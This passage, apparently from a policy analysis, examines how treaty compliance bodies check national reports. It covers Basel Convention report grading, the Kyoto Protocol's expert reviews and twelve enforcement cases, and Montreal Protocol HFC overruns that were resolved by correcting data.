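Unlike the Paris committee, which checks only whether a document has arrived, the Basel Convention's committee also checks whether the government has answered every question in it. Few governments submit a complete report by the deadline. According to a meeting summary by IISD (2012), a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, the committee noted in 2012 that no party had met the annual reporting duty for both 2009 and 2010, though some may have met it in one of those years.

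### Why the form is hard to complete

Article 13(3) of the Convention requires each party to report each year on the hazardous and other wastes it exported and imported, including the amounts, types, destinations and disposal methods. The party must also report accidents, disposals that did not go as planned, and its efforts to reduce waste and carry out the treaty.

Before a government can count its waste, it has to decide which wastes to include. A tonne of a particular CFC is the same in every country, but countries disagree about which wastes are hazardous. The Convention has its own lists, and a country can add others under its national law. The treaty also covers "other wastes", such as household rubbish and some plastic and electronic waste. A ministry whose statistics use different categories has to convert them before it can fill in the form. In 2012 the committee wanted the secretariat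 and the treaty's regional centres to help countries do this.

Some countries also lack an inventory, meaning a national estimate of how much hazardous waste arises and where it goes. A ministry that controls a refrigerant can start with a fairly short list of importers, but hazardous waste comes from hospitals, garages, factories and ports. Rolph Payet, the treaty's executive secretary, noted in the Basel Convention's *The Compliance Committees of the Basel and Rotterdam Conventions meet back-to-back* (2022) that the treaty's duties involve "a vast number of sectors and stakeholders". A ministry also struggles to compile an inventory when no law obliges companies to supply the figures. In 2019 the Basel Convention's parties asked the secretariat to give countries more help with inventories and with the laws and institutions behind them.

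Even when the information exists, several agencies may each hold part of it. One authority approves shipments, while customs officers and police are more likely to find the illegal ones, which the form also covers. In 2019 the parties told the committee to find out why these agencies coordinated poorly and why so little information about illegal traffic reached the secretariat.

### How the committee grades a report

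The Basel Convention's parties adopted the current grading rules in a 2017 decision. The committee puts each party into one of five categories: complete and on time, complete but late, incomplete but on time, incomplete and late, or not reported. A report is on time if it meets the year-end deadline, and complete if the party has answered every question and sub-question not marked optional. A report missing one required answer therefore counts as incomplete, just as a mostly blank one does.

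Under the rules, vague answers such as "in preparation", "no data available" and "no information" also make a report incomplete, but a figure that the party calls "provisional" or "estimated" counts as a full answer. This gives governments a reason to produce an estimate, which is usually more useful than a blank. But an official who admits to having no data gets a worse grade than one who makes up a number and calls it an estimate. A body that copied this rule could reduce the problem by requiring parties to explain in a sentence how they reached each estimate.

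A party's grade can change after the first count because a missing report arrives or because the grading is corrected. Parties can comment on draft grades, and thirteen did so on the draft for 2016. The meeting papers of the Basel Convention (2020) record that the secretariat then corrected its review of one table in the form, which moved Bolivia, Iceland and Lithuania from "incomplete" to "complete". Without a chance to comment or a second check, the committee might have published the wrong grade for all three.

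### More complete reports, but few new reporters

The parties set collective targets for these grades, shown in brackets below.

| Year covered | Complete and on time | Complete, on time or late | Any report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8% (10%) | 14% (20%) | about 60% |
| 2015 | 6% (10%) | 18% (20%) | about 56% |
| 2018, draft | 20% (25%) | 30% (50%) | 58% (70%) |
| 2019, draft | 25% (25%) | 34% (50%) | 60% (70%) |

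The figures for 2014 and 2015 come from the parties' 2019 decision, and those for 2018 and 2019 from a briefing by the Basel Convention (2023). According to the decision, 75 reports were missing for 2014 and 81 for 2015. The approximate shares in the last column assume about 185 parties. For 2013, the parties measured timeliness and completeness separately, and found that 22 per cent of reports were on time, against a target of 30 per cent, and 7 per cent were complete, against a target of 20 per cent.

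Between 2015 and 2019, the share of complete reports almost doubled, and the share that were both complete and on time quadrupled. The share of parties that sent any report barely changed. Governments that already reported were probably reporting better, while about two-fifths of parties still sent nothing. Part of the improvement may also come from a revised form, which parties began to use for their 2016 data.

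The 2019 result was the first to reach a target for complete and punctual reports, but it is hard to conclude much from that because the targets changed so often. The 2017 decision called for 10 per cent of the reports for 2014 and 2015 to be complete and on time, and for another 20 per cent to be complete but late. When the parties reviewed the results two years later, they counted all complete reports towards the 20 per cent target, including punctual ones, and still missed it. Under the original wording, which counted only the late ones, the results were much further from the target, at 6 per cent for 2014 and 12 per cent for 2015. The parties then set targets of 25 and 50 per cent for 2016 and 2017.

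The parties named the countries that had sent complete reports on time: 15 for 2014 and 12 for 2015. Seven appear on both lists: Australia, Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, Estonia, Guinea-Bissau, Poland and South Africa. This is an improvement on 2009 and 2010, when no country met the reporting duty in both years, although the grading rules had changed in between. Japan, Norway and Switzerland, which help pay for poorer countries to comply, are on neither list. Since one unanswered question is enough to make a report incomplete, a country's absence from the lists is little evidence of how good its data are.

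In June 2026 the committee had draft grades for 2022 and 2023 to consider, according to Basel Convention meeting papers (2026). The targets for those years are the same as for 2018 and 2019. Results up to 2019 cannot show whether the improvement lasted, particularly because the pandemic began before the 2019 reports were due.

A party can go years without reporting before the committee considers anything stronger than help or a warning. From 2019 the parties had the committee study further measures for those that had sent no report for two or more years. The Convention's current instructions raise the threshold to five years, counting from the report for 2018.

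### Who brings the cases

Grading covers every party, but the committee also takes up individual countries' difficulties through what the Convention calls "specific submissions". It received none until after 2008. The committee blamed this partly on the rules, which did not let it open a case itself or act on information from campaign groups, and partly on having no money to offer a country that came forward.

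The Basel Convention's history of the procedure records ten cases over the following few years. Chemycal, a news service on chemicals regulation, republished a notice that includes those the committee considered in 2022.

| Who opened the case | First ten cases, to 2011 | Eight cases considered in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The party itself | 1 | 2, on national legislation |
| Another party | 0 | 0 |
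| The secretariat | 9 | 6, on reporting |

As of April 2024, no party had brought a case against another. The secretariat had opened 13 cases by October 2018, all for missing reports or a party's failure to name the officials other countries should contact about waste shipments.

The secretariat can open these cases because every party must provide the information, so its absence proves a failure. For a time the secretariat could also open cases about three other duties, including notifying it of any extra wastes that national law treats as hazardous. It never did, because a country with no such law has nothing to notify, and the secretariat can't tell that country from one that has ignored the duty. In 2019 the parties agreed not to extend the power. A treaty could avoid the problem by requiring every party to reply, even if only to state that it has nothing to declare.

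The secretariat also opened far fewer cases than the rules allowed. In June 2018, 81 parties had sent no report for 2015, yet the secretariat had opened only 13 cases in about a decade. Under the Paris Agreement's automatic rule, the missing 2015 reports alone would have produced dozens. The Basel committee could not have handled that many, because the secretariat consults each party before opening a case and the committee then works with the party on a plan. But this process lets the committee learn why a government is struggling, and the committee may be able to pay for a remedy.

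The committee's caseload is growing slowly. In June 2026 it worked with a record eleven parties on reporting and legislation, according to the BRS Conventions' *Historic First Joint Session Brings Together Compliance Committees* (2026), a press release from the secretariat that Basel shares with two chemicals treaties. The committee planned to return to the open cases in February 2027.

### Togo's case and the implementation fund

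Togo's case shows how slow this work can be. In November 2012 the committee approved a "compliance action plan" under which Togo would build a national inventory of hazardous waste. It set aside up to US$50,000 for this from the Convention's implementation fund. Bhutan got the same terms.

A decade later Togo was still before the committee, now with a case it had brought itself about its national legislation. The committee took several decisions on this case at its fourteenth meeting, which began in 2020. A UN treaty database indexes one of them, the Basel Convention's *Submission by Togo*, under "allocation" and "funds", so Togo probably received more money. The committee reviewed Togo's progress with its plan in November 2022 and adopted a further decision in June 2024. The legislation matters to the inventory because a ministry needs the power to demand current figures every year.

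Liberia took about as long. The committee reminded it of its reporting duties in 2012 and closed its case in November 2022.

Colombia, Japan, Norway and Switzerland have paid into the fund, and nine parties had drawn on it by April 2024. In 2017 the parties noted that the fund had helped seven countries, three of which had returned to compliance with the reporting duty. Seven cases are too few to judge the fund by, and some of the plans were probably unfinished. By 2019 the committee had also resolved the cases of Libya and Turkmenistan without money from the fund.

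A country can also return to full compliance with its reporting duties. Guinea-Bissau, one of the countries the committee reminded of its duties in 2012, was among the few to send complete reports on time for both 2014 and 2015, and its case was closed by 2019.

### What a perfect grade leaves out

Under the 2017 rules, the committee must presume that what parties report is accurate, although the secretariat may check its quality. This makes it possible to grade about 190 parties with a small staff, but it also means an invented figure gets the same grade as a measured one. The UN uses the number of parties that send the required information as an indicator for the Sustainable Development Goals, so a false report can also count as progress toward those goals.

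Waste shipments can be checked without trusting either country, because each shipment should appear in both the exporter's report and the importer's. The Basel Convention's meeting papers show that in 2024 the secretariat compared the export and import tables for 2020 and 2021 to look for discrepancies. Mismatches can arise without anyone lying, because two countries may classify the same cargo differently or record it in different years. The check also requires both reports, and if 60 per cent of parties report, only about 36 per cent of all possible pairs of countries have both. Coverage of the actual trade could be better if the main traders report, but a country that doesn't report also makes its partners' mistakes harder to find. The check can't detect a shipment that neither country declares.

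According to the 2023 briefing, parties reported 914 closed cases of illegal shipments for 2018 and 1,048 for 2019, mostly involving electronic waste and scrap vehicles. Around 70 per cent of the parties that reported for 2018, and 75 per cent for 2019, said they had closed none, so about 30 countries accounted for all the cases each year. Half of them were in the UN's group of Western European and other states. The figures probably depend more on where customs officers look than on where the waste goes. A country that reports no illegal traffic may have none, or it may not be checking containers.

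Hardly any illegal traffic reaches the committee as a case against a party. The secretariat's 13 cases up to 2018 were about reports and contacts, and those the committee considered in 2022 and 2026 were about reporting and legislation. The committee treats illegal traffic as a general problem, on which it writes guidance and collects statistics.

One reason is that the offender is usually a company, and a government that catches it is doing what the treaty requires. Another is that the secretariat can't open a case about a shipment, and a country that has received illegal waste would have to accuse another government to open one. It has little reason to, because the Convention already obliges the exporting country to make sure the waste goes back if the exporter was at fault. Once the containers are gone, the receiving country has what it wanted, and the committee may only see the shipment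 as a number in a table.

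## Checking the system behind the figures: the Kyoto Protocol

The Basel committee has to presume that parties' figures are accurate. Under the Kyoto Protocol, expert review teams checked the figures first. They also looked at the offices, databases and laws behind them. Most of the countries that came before the Protocol's compliance committee did so because of weaknesses in these systems.

### From inventory to expert review

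A greenhouse gas inventory is mostly calculated, because nobody can directly measure the emissions of every vehicle and farm animal. Government statisticians take a measure of activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, and multiply it by the gas each tonne is expected to release. A developed country had to submit its inventory by 15 April each year, a little over 15 months after the end of the latest year it covered. The Protocol also required a "national system", which the UNFCCC defines as the institutional, legal and procedural arrangements for estimating, reporting and archiving emissions.

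*Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* describes how an inventory was then reviewed. The secretariat made some initial checks, and then a team of experts in energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste spent a week on the inventory. The team either visited the country or met in Bonn, where it covered three to five countries at once. It sent the country a list of problems, considered the answers, and let the country comment on a draft before finishing its report.

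A review visit took about 150 working days per country and a review in Bonn about 83, counting both experts and secretariat staff. The yearly total for around 40 countries was roughly 4,000 working days. These are estimates from a survey that 46 of about 200 invited people answered.

Lecture slides in the University of Eastern Finland's *Compliance mechanisms in Kyoto* (2020), however, describe the reviews as "procedural checks". The experts checked whether a country had followed the agreed methods and left nothing out, but they did not compare its total with independent measurements. A country could follow the methods properly and still report a total some way from its true emissions. National totals usually had an uncertainty of 3 to 8 per cent, but this did not affect whether a country was judged to have met its target. A country that reported emissions 1 per cent above its limit was in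 breach even if its true emissions were below the limit, and one that reported 1 per cent below could have exceeded its limit without being found in breach.

The study also tested whether the reviews changed the numbers, by comparing successive estimates of each country's emissions in 2008. Most changes were smaller than 3 per cent, and decreases were about as common as increases. The study therefore proposed a cheaper review that would focus less on small problems. That may be sensible for countries with an established system, but the comparison provides little evidence about the value of review in general. It covers inventories submitted from 2010 to 2014, when most countries already had well-established systems, and it can't show what governments would have submitted if they had expected no review.

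### Adjusting a weak estimate

If a country left out a source of emissions or used a poor method, the reviewers first asked it to correct the problem. If the country didn't, they could recommend a "conservative adjustment", which replaced its estimate with a cautious one.

Suppose that Verania, the invented country from the first section, has an emissions target and reports 10,000,000 tonnes for the year. This includes 400,000 tonnes from landfills, but the ministry has left out the older sites. Using a standard method, the reviewers estimate 500,000 tonnes for all the landfills. They then multiply by a safety factor, here an invented 1.1, because their own estimate is uncertain:

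500,000 × 1.1 = 550,000 tonnes

10,000,000 − 400,000 + 550,000 = 10,150,000 tonnes

Verania must now account for another 150,000 tonnes. If its landfills really emitted 520,000 tonnes, 30,000 of the added tonnes were never emitted, and Verania could have avoided having to account for them by estimating its emissions properly. For the baseline year, reviewers choose a low estimate instead, because an inflated baseline would give the country a larger allowance.

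When a committee can only ask for missing data, a country can look better by leaving a blank, because someone may read it as zero. Kyoto reversed this incentive by making a country look worse if its inventory had a gap. The method depends on outsiders being able to make a reasonable estimate of their own. They often can for emissions, because fuel sales, livestock numbers and similar statistics are collected for other purposes.

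A country could accept an adjustment or contest it before the Compliance Committee, according to the GHG Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge*. Kazakhstan and its reviewers disagreed about emissions from coking coal in 2013, 2014 and 2015. The UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol compliance procedure with respect to Kazakhstan* records that the committee's enforcement branch consulted two experts and provisionally sided with the reviewers. Kazakhstan sent no comments, and the branch applied the adjustment in June 2019.

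### From a problem to a case

Most of the problems that reviewers found never reached the committee. The UNFCCC's *Decision on the questions of implementation with respect to Kazakhstan* (2023) quotes the rule that reviewers could raise a question of implementation only if a problem concerned a mandatory requirement that affected the country's commitments, and the problem remained after the country had a chance to correct it. Reviewers noted lesser problems in their report without referring them to the committee.

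Each country had to submit an initial report that set out its emissions allowance and showed that it could keep proper accounts. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) shows that reviewers had completed 36 reviews of these reports by October 2008. They raised questions of implementation about only two countries, Greece and Canada.

Once a question arrived, the committee's officers assigned it to one of the two branches. The enforcement branch dealt with emissions targets, the main reporting rules and the right to take part in the carbon market. It first decided whether to proceed. The country could then send a written defence and ask for a hearing, and the branch could call in its own experts. The branch adopted a preliminary finding, gave the country time to respond, and issued a final decision.

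The committee depended heavily on the review teams, and by 2008 it was reporting a shortage of experts and concerns about whether different teams applied the rules in the same way. Some reviews were also late. Reviewers had a year to complete each initial review but took almost 13 months over Canada's and nearly 14 over the European Community's. A country might have fixed a problem by the time the branch considered it.

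### The twelve enforcement proceedings

The Protocol gave each developed country with a target one emission unit for each tonne it could emit. The country kept its units in a registry, which works like an online bank account, and could buy and sell them. After each period, countries had extra time to finish trading. They then had to "retire" one unit for every tonne they had emitted, by moving it to an account from which it could not be sold.

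A country could therefore face a case over a weak system for compiling its inventory, a registry that did not work, or mistakes in its accounting for units. It could also face one over an overrun, meaning that it had emitted more than all the units it held could cover. The UNFCCC lists twelve enforcement proceedings.

| Country | Decision | Fault | Consequence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 2008 | Reporting system: continuity in doubt after staff changes | Barred from carbon market | Cleared November 2008 |
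| Canada | June 2008 | Registry: not in place at the time of review | None | Dropped after a hearing |
| Croatia | 2009 | Accounting: allowance based on a disputed baseline | Barred from carbon market | Cleared 2012 |
| Bulgaria | 2010 | Reporting system | Barred from carbon market | Cleared 2011 |
| Romania | 2011 | Reporting system | Barred from carbon market | Cleared 2012 |
| Ukraine | October 2011 | Reporting system | Barred from carbon market | Cleared March 2012 |
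| Lithuania | 2011 | Reporting system | Barred from carbon market | Cleared 2012 |
| Slovakia | 2012 | Reporting system | Declared in non-compliance | Cleared 2013 |
| Ukraine | 2016 | Accounting: late and inconsistent final report, too few units retired | Plan required | Cleared 2017 |
| Monaco | August 2018 | Reporting system: inventories repeatedly late | Plan required | Cleared February 2021 |
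| Kazakhstan | June 2019 and January 2021 | Reporting system and registry | Barred from carbon market, plan required | Closed September 2023 because the rules no longer applied |
| Liechtenstein | February 2025 | Accounting: no units retired | Deduction of 1.3 times the excess, plan required, barred from selling units | Cleared September 2025 |

Eight of the twelve proceedings, including Kazakhstan's, concerned a reporting system. Kazakhstan's also involved its registry, Canada's concerned only a registry, and the other three concerned accounting. The branch did not establish in any of the twelve that a country had emitted more than its units could cover. It did formally find Liechtenstein in breach of its emissions target, so a count by legal label would be slightly different.

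The Kyoto cases can therefore fairly be described as mostly reporting failures, but the review timetable is a big part of the reason. Reviewers examined around 40 inventories a year, and each review could reveal a weak reporting system. They could check whether a country had met its target only twice, after the first period ended in 2012 and after the second ended in 2020.

Croatia's case resembles the baseline requests that take up much of the Montreal committee's time. Croatia had added 3.5 million tonnes to its figure for 1990 emissions, which gave it a larger allowance. The parties to the UN climate convention had agreed to the addition, but the branch ruled that their decision did not apply under the Protocol. Croatia appealed and later withdrew the appeal. A country's legal limit can depend on such a disagreement even when nobody disputes its current emissions.

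### Greece

Greece was the first country the branch found in non-compliance. A contractor had been preparing Greece's inventory, and in the first half of 2007 the environment ministry took over the technical work. The reviewers examined Greece's initial report during this handover and could not meet the staff who were taking over. They also lacked information about how the old team would pass on its knowledge and who would be responsible for what. The inventory due on 15 April 2007 did not arrive until 23 November. By early 2008 the ministry had passed part of the technical work to another contractor.

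The reviewers' question of implementation reached the committee at the end of December 2007. The branch held a hearing on 4 and 5 March 2008 and took advice from experts, two of whom had been on the review team. Greece described its new arrangements. The branch accepted that Greece had made progress, but still doubted whether the new staff were technically competent and whether the system could deliver on time or keep working after another handover. The members adopted the preliminary finding by consensus on 6 March.

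Greece sent further information in April, and its next inventory was due on the 15th. The UNFCCC's *Final decision* (2008), adopted two days later, explains that submitting the inventory on time would not be enough, because the question was whether Greece could keep producing good inventories. The branch confirmed its finding by eight votes to one. It declared Greece in non-compliance, gave it three months to submit a plan, and barred it from the Protocol's carbon market until it resolved the problem. The branch also wanted reviewers to visit Greece and examine an inventory from the new system.

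Greece submitted its plan in July, one day before the three months were up. According to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties, the branch asked for a revised version in October and restored Greece's access to the market on 13 November, after a ban of almost seven months.

The ban also protected other countries, though it may seem a harsh response to a staffing problem when the branch had not found that Greece's emissions were over its limit. If a government undercounts its emissions by a million tonnes, it appears to have a million units to spare. It can sell them to another country, which can then emit a million tonnes more, so the undercount leads to more pollution. A market in units therefore needs some assurance about the sellers' accounts before any sale.

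### What losing access to the market achieved

Ukraine's first case was even shorter, and the country lost access for only about five months. The branch made its decision on 12 October 2011, Ukraine submitted a plan that December and updated reports in February, and the branch restored its access on 9 March 2012, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

Monaco's case took much longer to resolve. Its 2017 inventory, due in April, arrived on 20 September, and earlier ones had also been late. Monaco told the branch that it had trouble finding and keeping enough experts, which is plausible in such a small state. The UNFCCC's *Final decision* (2018) required Monaco to submit a plan but did not bar it from the market. By then Monaco's 2018 inventory had arrived on time, but the case stayed open for another 29 months while the branch waited for a law that would require people to supply the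 data. The UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the questions of implementation* (2021) records that the branch closed the case only after Monaco's seventh progress report.

The threat to trading may well have been one reason Greece and Ukraine acted quickly. But the comparison with Monaco is weak evidence for this, because Monaco had different repairs to make, including passing a law.

The penalty is weak against a country that cannot trade, as Kazakhstan's case shows. Reviewers found that Kazakhstan had no working registry, had left out required information on land use, and had not reported its emission units in the standard tables. In June 2019 the branch barred it from the carbon market, but without a registry it could not have traded units anyway. Kazakhstan took more than six months to submit a plan that was due within three, and in January 2021 the branch made a second finding on largely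 the same problems.

Kazakhstan then improved its national system and began reporting its units, but reviewers found that it still had not fixed its land-use reporting. The branch closed the case anyway in September 2023, concluding that the questions were "no longer relevant". Kazakhstan had never accepted the amendment that set the targets for the second period, and the arrangement under which countries followed the amendment before it took effect had expired at the end of 2020. A count of closed cases would include this one alongside Greece's, although Greece had satisfied the branch and Kazakhstan was just no longer bound by the rules.

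### Liechtenstein: over the limit on paper

Liechtenstein's case was the last, and the only one in which the branch found a country in breach of its emissions target. Liechtenstein had until 9 September 2023 to retire enough units to cover its emissions from 2013 to 2020. It had more than enough units in its registry but did not retire any. The test compares emissions with retired units only, so all of Liechtenstein's emissions over the eight years counted as excess.

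According to the UNFCCC's *Final decision* (2025), Liechtenstein gave administrative reasons: it had changed its registry system and had trouble accessing it, staff had left without passing on what they knew, and the people responsible were not sufficiently aware of the need to retire units. Liechtenstein offered to retire the units at once, but the central computer system that processes all such transactions no longer allowed it. The branch accepted that the country held enough units, but confirmed on 4 February 2025 that it was in breach, because holding units does not meet the requirement to retire them.

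The branch then applied the standard penalties for exceeding an emissions target:

- It deducted 1.3 times the excess from Liechtenstein's allowance for the next period.
- It required a plan within three months.
- It barred the country from selling units.

The decision does not give the deduction in tonnes, but it states that Liechtenstein had units available in excess of 1,558,777 tonnes. If that figure is the country's total emissions, as the wording suggests, the deduction came to about 2.03 million tonnes. But there was no next period to deduct it from, because governments had never agreed on targets under the Protocol for the years after 2020. The ban on selling units can't have mattered much either, because the final period had closed.

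The plan did have some effect. Liechtenstein trained its staff, wrote down its procedures and arranged exchanges with officials elsewhere. The branch allowed it to retire the units "on an exceptional basis", and Liechtenstein did so on 9 September 2025, exactly two years after the deadline. The branch closed the case the next day, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025). It expected no further work and suggested that the parties consider abolishing the committee.

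Ukraine had been in a similar position after the first period. According to the Climate Litigation Database, its final report was late and did not match the central transaction records, and it had retired too few units to cover its emissions. *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol*, by Carbon Pulse, reported that Ukraine needed to move units it already held into its retirement account. IISD reported that the branch found a breach of the reporting rules but could not determine whether Ukraine had met its emissions target. Ukraine promised to complete the transactions once the central system allowed it to, according to slides published by the UNFCCC (2020), and the branch later closed the case.

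In both cases, the rules made an accounting failure look like excessive emissions. A compliance body could avoid some of this by retiring units automatically when a country holds enough, or by keeping its own system open long enough for countries to correct mistakes.

### Overruns that never became cases

Some countries emitted more than their original allowance, and the Protocol let them cover the excess by buying units. A country with an allowance of 100 million tonnes that emitted 110 million could buy 10 million units from countries with some to spare, or from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. It then retired 110 million units and complied in full. Nine countries, including Japan, Spain and Switzerland, covered an excess this way in the first period, and none faced a case over it because they had broken no rule.

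*Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* cites a 2016 study by Shishlov and colleagues, which concluded that every party except Ukraine had met its commitments for the first period. Parties met their commitments by holding enough units to cover their emissions, and they could buy units from each other. Plenty were for sale, because emissions in the former Soviet Union and central Europe had fallen steeply with the economic changes after 1990. The lack of overrun cases therefore doesn't show that every country kept its own emissions within its original allowance.

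Canada avoided a case for exceeding its emissions limit by withdrawing from the Protocol. Its target was to bring emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they had risen well above that level. In December 2011 the government gave the one year's notice that the Protocol required for withdrawal. Its environment minister put the cost of buying enough units to comply at about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended and long before anyone compared countries' emissions with their retired units. The only case against Canada was therefore the one about its registry, which the branch had dropped in 2008 once the registry was in place.

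This was probably the largest overrun in the Protocol's history, and it is not in the list of cases. The finding that every party but one complied also excludes Canada, because it covers only the countries that stayed. The penalties gave a country in Canada's position little reason to remain. It could spend billions on units, accept a deduction from a future allowance that it would itself have to negotiate, or leave without penalty under the treaty. Japan and Russia stayed in the Protocol but took no target for the second period, so any deduction from their next allowance would have had no effect.

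### The facilitative branch and the overdue reports of 2006

The committee's other branch was supposed to help countries before they got into serious trouble. It received its first request in May 2006, about missing reports. Developed countries had to send a broad account of their climate policies and a report showing progress towards their targets by 1 January that year. Only eight sent the progress report on time, according to the UNFCCC's *Draft conclusions proposed by the Chair* (2007).

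South Africa raised the matter on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The secretariat forwarded the complaint to 15 countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Russia. The branch then could not decide whether to take up the case. The UNFCCC's *Report to the Compliance Committee on the deliberations in the facilitative branch* (2006) records the votes.

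| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 4 | 4 | 2 | Failed |
| Do not proceed | 5 | 5 | 0 | Failed |
| Drop Latvia's case | 7 | 1 | 2 | Passed |
| Drop Slovenia's case | 7 | 1 | 2 | Passed |

Either decision required a three-quarters majority, not counting abstentions. Latvia and Slovenia had sent their documents by then, so the branch dropped their cases, but it never decided the other 13.

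The grounds given in the draft decision not to proceed were that South Africa had complained on behalf of a group, when the rules allowed complaints only from individual parties, and that the complaint neither named the countries concerned nor supplied evidence against them. The draft included no claim that the reports had arrived. The objections had some basis in the rules, but the secretariat knew which reports were missing, and the members who wanted to proceed proposed only to offer advice and help. Under an automatic trigger like the Paris Agreement's, the branch would not have needed to vote on whether the complaint was valid.

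Luxembourg was one of the 13. In October 2008, nearly three years after the deadline, it still had not sent its policy report, and the full committee recorded its "increasing concern".

The facilitative branch later took on the more regular work of reading the expert reviews for signs that a country needed help. In 2024 the secretariat distributed 27 review reports at random among the branch's members, who looked for problems that were "persistent" or "significant". The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2024) notes that, 18 years after the branch first met, its members were still unsure of the criteria for either term. The Paris committee must now apply almost the same test.

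## Telling a wrong figure from a real overrun

When a party to the Montreal Protocol reports consumption above its limit, it may have consumed too much, or its figure for the year or its baseline may be wrong. For 2024, the first year of HFC limits in most developing countries, sixteen parties reported figures above a limit on HFCs or another chemical. By July 2026, parties had eliminated half of these apparent overruns by correcting their data.

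### The formula behind a limit

The Protocol counts HFCs in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, meaning the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. (All the HFC figures below are in this unit.) The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Secretariat* (2025) gives the formula for most developing countries:

Baseline = average HFC consumption in 2020, 2021 and 2022 + 65% of the HCFC baseline

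HCFCs are older refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and a developing country's HCFC baseline is its average consumption in 2009 and 2010. Developing countries were still replacing HCFCs with HFCs when governments agreed on the formula, so its HCFC term leaves room for HFC use to grow. The HFC limit for 2024 equalled the HFC baseline.

Bosnia and Herzegovina had a limit of 1,066,653 tonnes for 2024 and reported consumption of 1,081,601, which is 14,948 tonnes too much. But it had also found mistakes in its baseline data. Customs had recorded one company's 2022 import under 2023 because it cleared late, and an officer had used the wrong codes for another company's goods. Correcting these errors added 61,763 tonnes to HFC consumption in 2022. The government had also reported an HCFC export for 2009 that really took place in 2010, and removing it added 6,154 tonnes to HCFC consumption in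 2009. The effect on the baseline was:

HFCs: 61,763 ÷ 3 = 20,588

HCFCs: 6,154 ÷ 2 × 0.65 = 2,000

New baseline: 1,066,653 + 20,588 + 2,000 = 1,089,241 tonnes

The 2024 consumption figure had not changed, but it was now 7,640 tonnes below the limit. Moving an import from 2023 to 2022 did not affect the country's compliance in 2023, because it had no HFC limit that year. The government supported its request with packing lists, customs records and statements from the companies. The parties approved it in November 2025, along with requests from ten other countries (Ozone Secretariat, *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, 2025).

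A correctly calculated baseline can still allow a country far more than it uses. In its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, calculated that developing countries' HCFC consumption in 2020 to 2022 averaged only 41 per cent of its baseline, so the 65 per cent term overestimated how much replacement was still to come. Botswana used an average of 154,645 tonnes of HFCs in those years, against a baseline of 389,992 tonnes. By 2024 its consumption had more than doubled without an overrun.

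### What became of the sixteen cases

The secretariat compares each party's report with its limits and writes to the party if a figure exceeds its limit and no exemption explains it. The party then has three months to clear the matter up before the secretariat takes it to the committee. The first letter can take months to arrive. Tajikistan sent its 2023 figures in October 2024, and the secretariat queried them in July 2025.

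The table sorts the possible overruns for 2024 that the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee listed in the report of its July 2026 meeting.

| Position in July 2026 | Parties | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Party corrected its 2024 figure and was within the limit | Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda, Zambia | 6 |
| Party's baseline data changed and it was within the limit | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Morocco | 2 |
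| Explanation or baseline request still open | Cabo Verde, Guinea, Mali | 3 |
| Party did not dispute the overrun | Israel, North Korea, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan | 4 |
| Committee deferred the question | Saint Lucia | 1 |

Israel's and North Korea's cases concerned HCFCs, which leaves 14 for HFCs. The 16 parties with possible overruns in the committee's 2025 report can't be the same 16, because Cabo Verde had not yet reported when the secretariat presented that list. The July 2026 list leaves out Nauru, which reported 1,402 tonnes against a limit of 1,204 and then received a higher baseline. Including Nauru would bring the total to 17 cases, nine of them resolved by corrections.

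Some of the years need checking too. In its July 2026 report, the committee dated Zambia's original overrun to 2023 but the correction to 2024. Its 2025 report and its draft decision for the parties both give 2024, so 2023 is probably a slip. Tajikistan's case involves both years, because the parties found it in breach for 2023, when it used 457,613 tonnes against a limit of 424,270, and it then reported almost the same amount for 2024.

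A published list of overruns can soon be out of date. In December 2025 the Environmental Investigation Agency counted 14 developing countries above their HFC baselines, 11 of them by at least a quarter, and said it was "deeply concerned" by the overconsumption. These are not exactly the 14 in the table, because the agency also used some 2023 data and did not cover Tajikistan, which the treaty groups with developed countries. At the time, Mozambique's reported consumption was 81 per cent over its limit and Uganda's was more than double its limit. Seven months later, both countries were compliant on their corrected figures.

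### When the annual figure is wrong

Zambia first reported 1,166,837 tonnes for 2024, two-thirds above its limit of 699,513. In early October 2025 it blamed a typing error. At the end of that month it sent a new figure of 857,857 tonnes, still above the limit. In November the parties declared Zambia in non-compliance based on the new figure.

The real explanation came in March 2026. Many refrigerants are mixtures, and Zambia had counted some of them twice, once as the mixture and again as the separate chemicals in it. For example, R-410A is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125. If an official enters ten tonnes of R-410A and then five tonnes of each ingredient, ten tonnes of imports are recorded as twenty. Zambia removed the duplicates and checked the result against records from its revenue authority and statistics agency. The parties had already formally found Zambia in breach over consumption that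 never happened, but the committee accepted the new figure in July and closed the case.

The committee did not record any check on whether Zambia had made the same mistake in 2020, 2021 or 2022. If Zambia had, its baseline would be too high, and correcting only the 2024 figure would leave its limit too high as well. When a party finds an error in its method, a compliance body should ask it to correct the figures for every year in which it used that method.

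Eritrea reported 169,266 tonnes against a limit of 169,249, an overrun equal to only about 12 kilograms of HFC-134a, another common refrigerant. The Environmental Investigation Agency gives Eritrea's consumption as 169,236 tonnes, which is 13 below the limit and may be the corrected figure. Eritrea and Zambia then reported overruns for 2025 and corrected those too.

Changing an annual figure takes less evidence than changing a baseline. According to the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee, a party can ask the secretariat for the correction and attach a note explaining it. North Korea's 2021 HCFC figures were above its agreed levels by 0.03 tonnes of consumption and 0.01 tonnes of production. It told the secretariat in person that a calculation error explained the figures, but it never asked for a correction, so they still counted as an overrun.

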